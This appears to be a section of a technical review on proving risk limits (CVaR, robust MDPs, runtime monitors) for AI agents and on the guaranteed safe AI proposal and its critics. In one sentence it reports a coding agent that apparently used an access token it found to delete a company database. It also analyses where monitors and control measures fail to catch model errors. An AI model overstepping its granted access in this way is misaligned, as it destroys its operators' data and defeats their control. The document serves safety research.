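CVaR offers some protection here. By its dual form, it is the highest average cost under any distribution that makes no run more than 1/α times likelier than the model does. If the true distribution is one of these, the true average cost is at most d. At α = 1% the factor is 100, so the model may understate the probability of every disaster a hundredfold and the agent's average cost will still be at most 10 minutes. Chow and colleagues present this as a reason to plan with CVaR. (The mistake in their recursion concerned choosing a policy and doesn't affect the bound.)

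The guarantee covers only the average cost, and the tail can be far worse than the limit. Suppose that in the model the agent causes a 10,000-minute outage in one run out of 100,000, which gives a CVaR at 1% of 10 minutes. If the real frequency is one in 1,000, the average cost is 10 minutes, as guaranteed, but the CVaR at 1% is 1,000 minutes.

An operator who wants the tail limit itself to hold in reality despite model errors has to prove a stricter limit in the model. If no run is more than k times likelier in reality than in the model, a CVaR limit at tail fraction α in the model implies the same limit at kα in reality, provided kα is at most 1. For example, if real runs can be up to ten times likelier than modelled, guaranteeing a CVaR of at most 10 over the worst 1% of real runs requires the checker to prove that limit over the worst 0.1% of modelled runs.

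Small errors at each step can reach the factor because they multiply along a run. If the model understates the probability of each step's outcome by a factor of 1.1, the true probability of the run after n steps is 1.1ⁿ times the model's, a factor that reaches 100 at about 48 steps. The table applies the same arithmetic to runs of 100 steps, with the proved limit of 10 at α = 1%.

| True probability at each step, relative to the model | Factor for the run | What the proof still guarantees | Chance of a 10,000-minute outage is at most |
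|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 1 | CVaR of 10 at 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% higher | 2.7 | CVaR of 10 at 2.7% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 3% higher | 19 | CVaR of 10 at 19% | 1 in 5,200 |
| 5% higher | 131 | average of 13 | 1 in 760 |
| 10% higher | 13,800 | average of 1,380 | 1 in 7 |

The factor grows as fast as the lower rows show only if the model understates the probability of the outcome at every step on the way to the harm. If a disaster has a single improbable cause and the other steps are nearly certain, a 10% error makes it only about 1.1 times as likely. But optimisation makes unfavourable cases more common than they would be by chance, because a search for the highest-reward policy tends to select actions whose risks the model understates.

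When the model has many small errors, a limit on entropic risk can give better protection than a limit on CVaR. The true average cost is at most ρ_θ(C) + K/θ, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the model. K adds up over the steps but is averaged over runs, while CVaR's condition applies to each costly run separately. Suppose each of 100 commands independently causes a one-minute outage with probability 1.1% instead of the modelled 1%. Then K is about 0.005, and at θ = 0.01 the term K/θ adds only about half a minute to the bound on the average.

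### Events the model leaves out

A tail constraint can't account for an event to which the model gives probability zero. Godbout and Durand point out that CVaR's dual form changes probabilities by multiplying them, so it affects only events that already have positive probability. For example, if the model doesn't include the access token that the PocketOS agent reportedly found, the run that deleted the database has probability zero, and making α smaller doesn't change that. Entropic risk, nested CVaR and the worst possible cost in the model have the same limitation.

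The operator can add a separate allowance for events the model omits. If such events occur in at most a fraction u of runs, and no run costs more than b, they add at most ub to the average cost and ub/α to the CVaR at level α. With u = 0.1% and b = 10,000 minutes, the allowance is 10 minutes for the average and 1,000 minutes for the CVaR at 1%. Rare omitted events can therefore matter more than all the risks the proof covers, and the operator can't estimate u from the model itself.

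Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 90%. The proof may then fail to cover nearly 10% of runs, and those could include all of the worst 1%. To keep the uncovered share below one in 100,000, ε would have to be about one in ten million.

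### Proving the limit for many models at once

In a *robust MDP*, the modeller gives a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single table, and the limit has to hold for all of them. If the true probabilities may be up to 10% higher than estimated at each step, the operator can include those higher probabilities in the set, so the protection continues beyond 48 steps. The set can also include transitions that never occurred in the data, as long as they lead to states in the model.

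The main difficulty is computation, as Chow and colleagues note that robust MDPs are NP-hard to solve in general. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the usual remedy, *rectangularity*, which lets the worst-case probabilities for one state, or one state and action, vary independently of those elsewhere. Standard step-by-step algorithms then find the best policy for an average reward or cost. If the company's servers all share one unknown failure rate, a rectangular set still allows a high rate on one server and a low rate on the next, so the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary. A compromise is to limit how many steps of a run can deviate from the estimates. Chow and colleagues cite work by Mannor and others showing that such problems can be tractable.

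Another option is to specify only a few features of the distribution. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) considers a neural network whose random inputs have a known mean and covariance but an otherwise unknown distribution. The method replaces the network's activation functions with quadratic inequalities that they always satisfy. It then uses convex optimisation to search for a proof that the CVaR of a chosen loss is within its limit for every distribution with that mean and covariance, including heavy-tailed ones.

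These distributions may include outcomes that nobody thought of, so the method avoids the problem of zero probabilities, but only if the mean and covariance are right. For a single cost, the worst-case CVaR is at most the left-hand side of the Cantelli constraint used for training, and it has the same weakness. If the data for agent C contain no outage, the worst-case CVaR is 0.

Kishida advises accounting for the uncertainty in these estimates when choosing the tail fraction, and checking the result against the CVaR of held-out data. The method is also far from handling a language-model agent. One of the experiments covers a single step of a controlled system with two state variables, and the matrices in the proof have a row for every neuron.

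### Watching the cost during the run

A monitor that adds up the cost as it occurs needs no probabilities. Suppose it hands control to a backup system once the total reaches m. If no single command can cost more than s, and the backup adds at most r, then no run costs more than m + s + r. The monitor works well against damage that builds up slowly, but it does little against the deletion of a database, where a command that takes seconds to run makes s 10,000 minutes.

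The monitor therefore has to act before the command runs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with a capable controller and a simpler, more conservative one. The capable controller stays in charge only while the simple one could still bring the system back to safety, and checking this requires looking just a few steps ahead. For the coding agent, the rule might be that every command must leave the company with a restorable copy of its data. Checking this is much easier than predicting everything the agent will do.

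Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. They add that switching a system off may itself be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the system needs a trustworthy backup. Monitoring finds common errors slowly. To have an 80% chance of noticing that commands fail 1.1% of the time instead of 1%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a monitor must observe about 63,000 commands. It finds rare errors too late, because if a disaster occurs in one run out of 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, the disaster may be the first sign that the model is wrong.

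### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues combine these elements in a general proposal called *guaranteed safe AI*. Its world model may give a set of probability distributions for what follows each action, as in a robust MDP. A specification assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier calculates or bounds that number. A CVaR limit can be written as a specification whose value is 1 if the policy meets the limit in the given model and 0 otherwise. The guarantee may be weaker than a proof that harm never occurs, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

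They want probabilistic specifications to express society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through public deliberation. Their example is a *societal risk curve*, which limits how many accidents of each size may happen per year. Applied to runs, the curve sets a quantile limit at every level of cost. Unlike a single CVaR limit, it can separately limit the probability of an enormous loss, even to zero. Verification against the curve would still be subject to any errors in the model's probabilities.

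Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by trustworthiness, from black-box simulators, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. They suggest using different levels for different parts of a system. People are especially hard to predict, so the model can list the ways a person might behave without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must then check them all.

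### The critics and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software for the Perseverance landing on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. In an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that someone who proves safety in a world model must still show that the model matches reality, and might do better to study the threats directly.

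*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model can be sound without being precise. A sound model has to include everything that might happen, but it may also include much that won't. For instance, one could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that formally verifying the safety of synthetic DNA is wildly beyond current biology, partly because the function of much human RNA is unknown.

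For the coding agent, the reply is convincing where permissions determine the damage. The model can allow the agent to issue any permitted command at any time. If the backups survive every possible sequence of these commands, the proof doesn't need an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. It still assumes that the agent can't find a password for the backup system, but engineers can test this by searching the files the agent can read. This kind of proof has worked in practice. The programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) notes that formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

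The critics are more persuasive about harm that passes through people. If the agent's error corrupts a report, the damage depends on who reads it and what they decide. Allowing for every possible decision brings back a worst-case limit, which almost no useful agent can meet. The alternative is to estimate how likely each decision is, possibly with little data. Supporters largely concede this. In the response to critics, they say the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but probably not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds, for his part, considers formal verification an important part of a wider portfolio.

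### Where the proposal stands

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience, along with a simplified version suitable for proofs, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of the simplification. For a tail constraint, that error would have to be small on rare transitions too, because a model that is wrong only about an event with a probability of one in 10,000 can have a very small average error.

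The largest effort to put the proposal into practice is a British government programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems for this work because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway.

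In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as director that year. In a thesis from May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses on tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs.

Making proofs easier to produce would remove much of the work of verification, but the four premises could still be false. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then examine carefully. Dickson expected AI to help more with proving theorems than with modelling the world. The response to critics replies that AI assistants can also draft models and search for counterexamples, as long as human experts can audit the result. Cybersecurity is a good place to test this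 because much of the environment is software, and the checker can work from the actual code.
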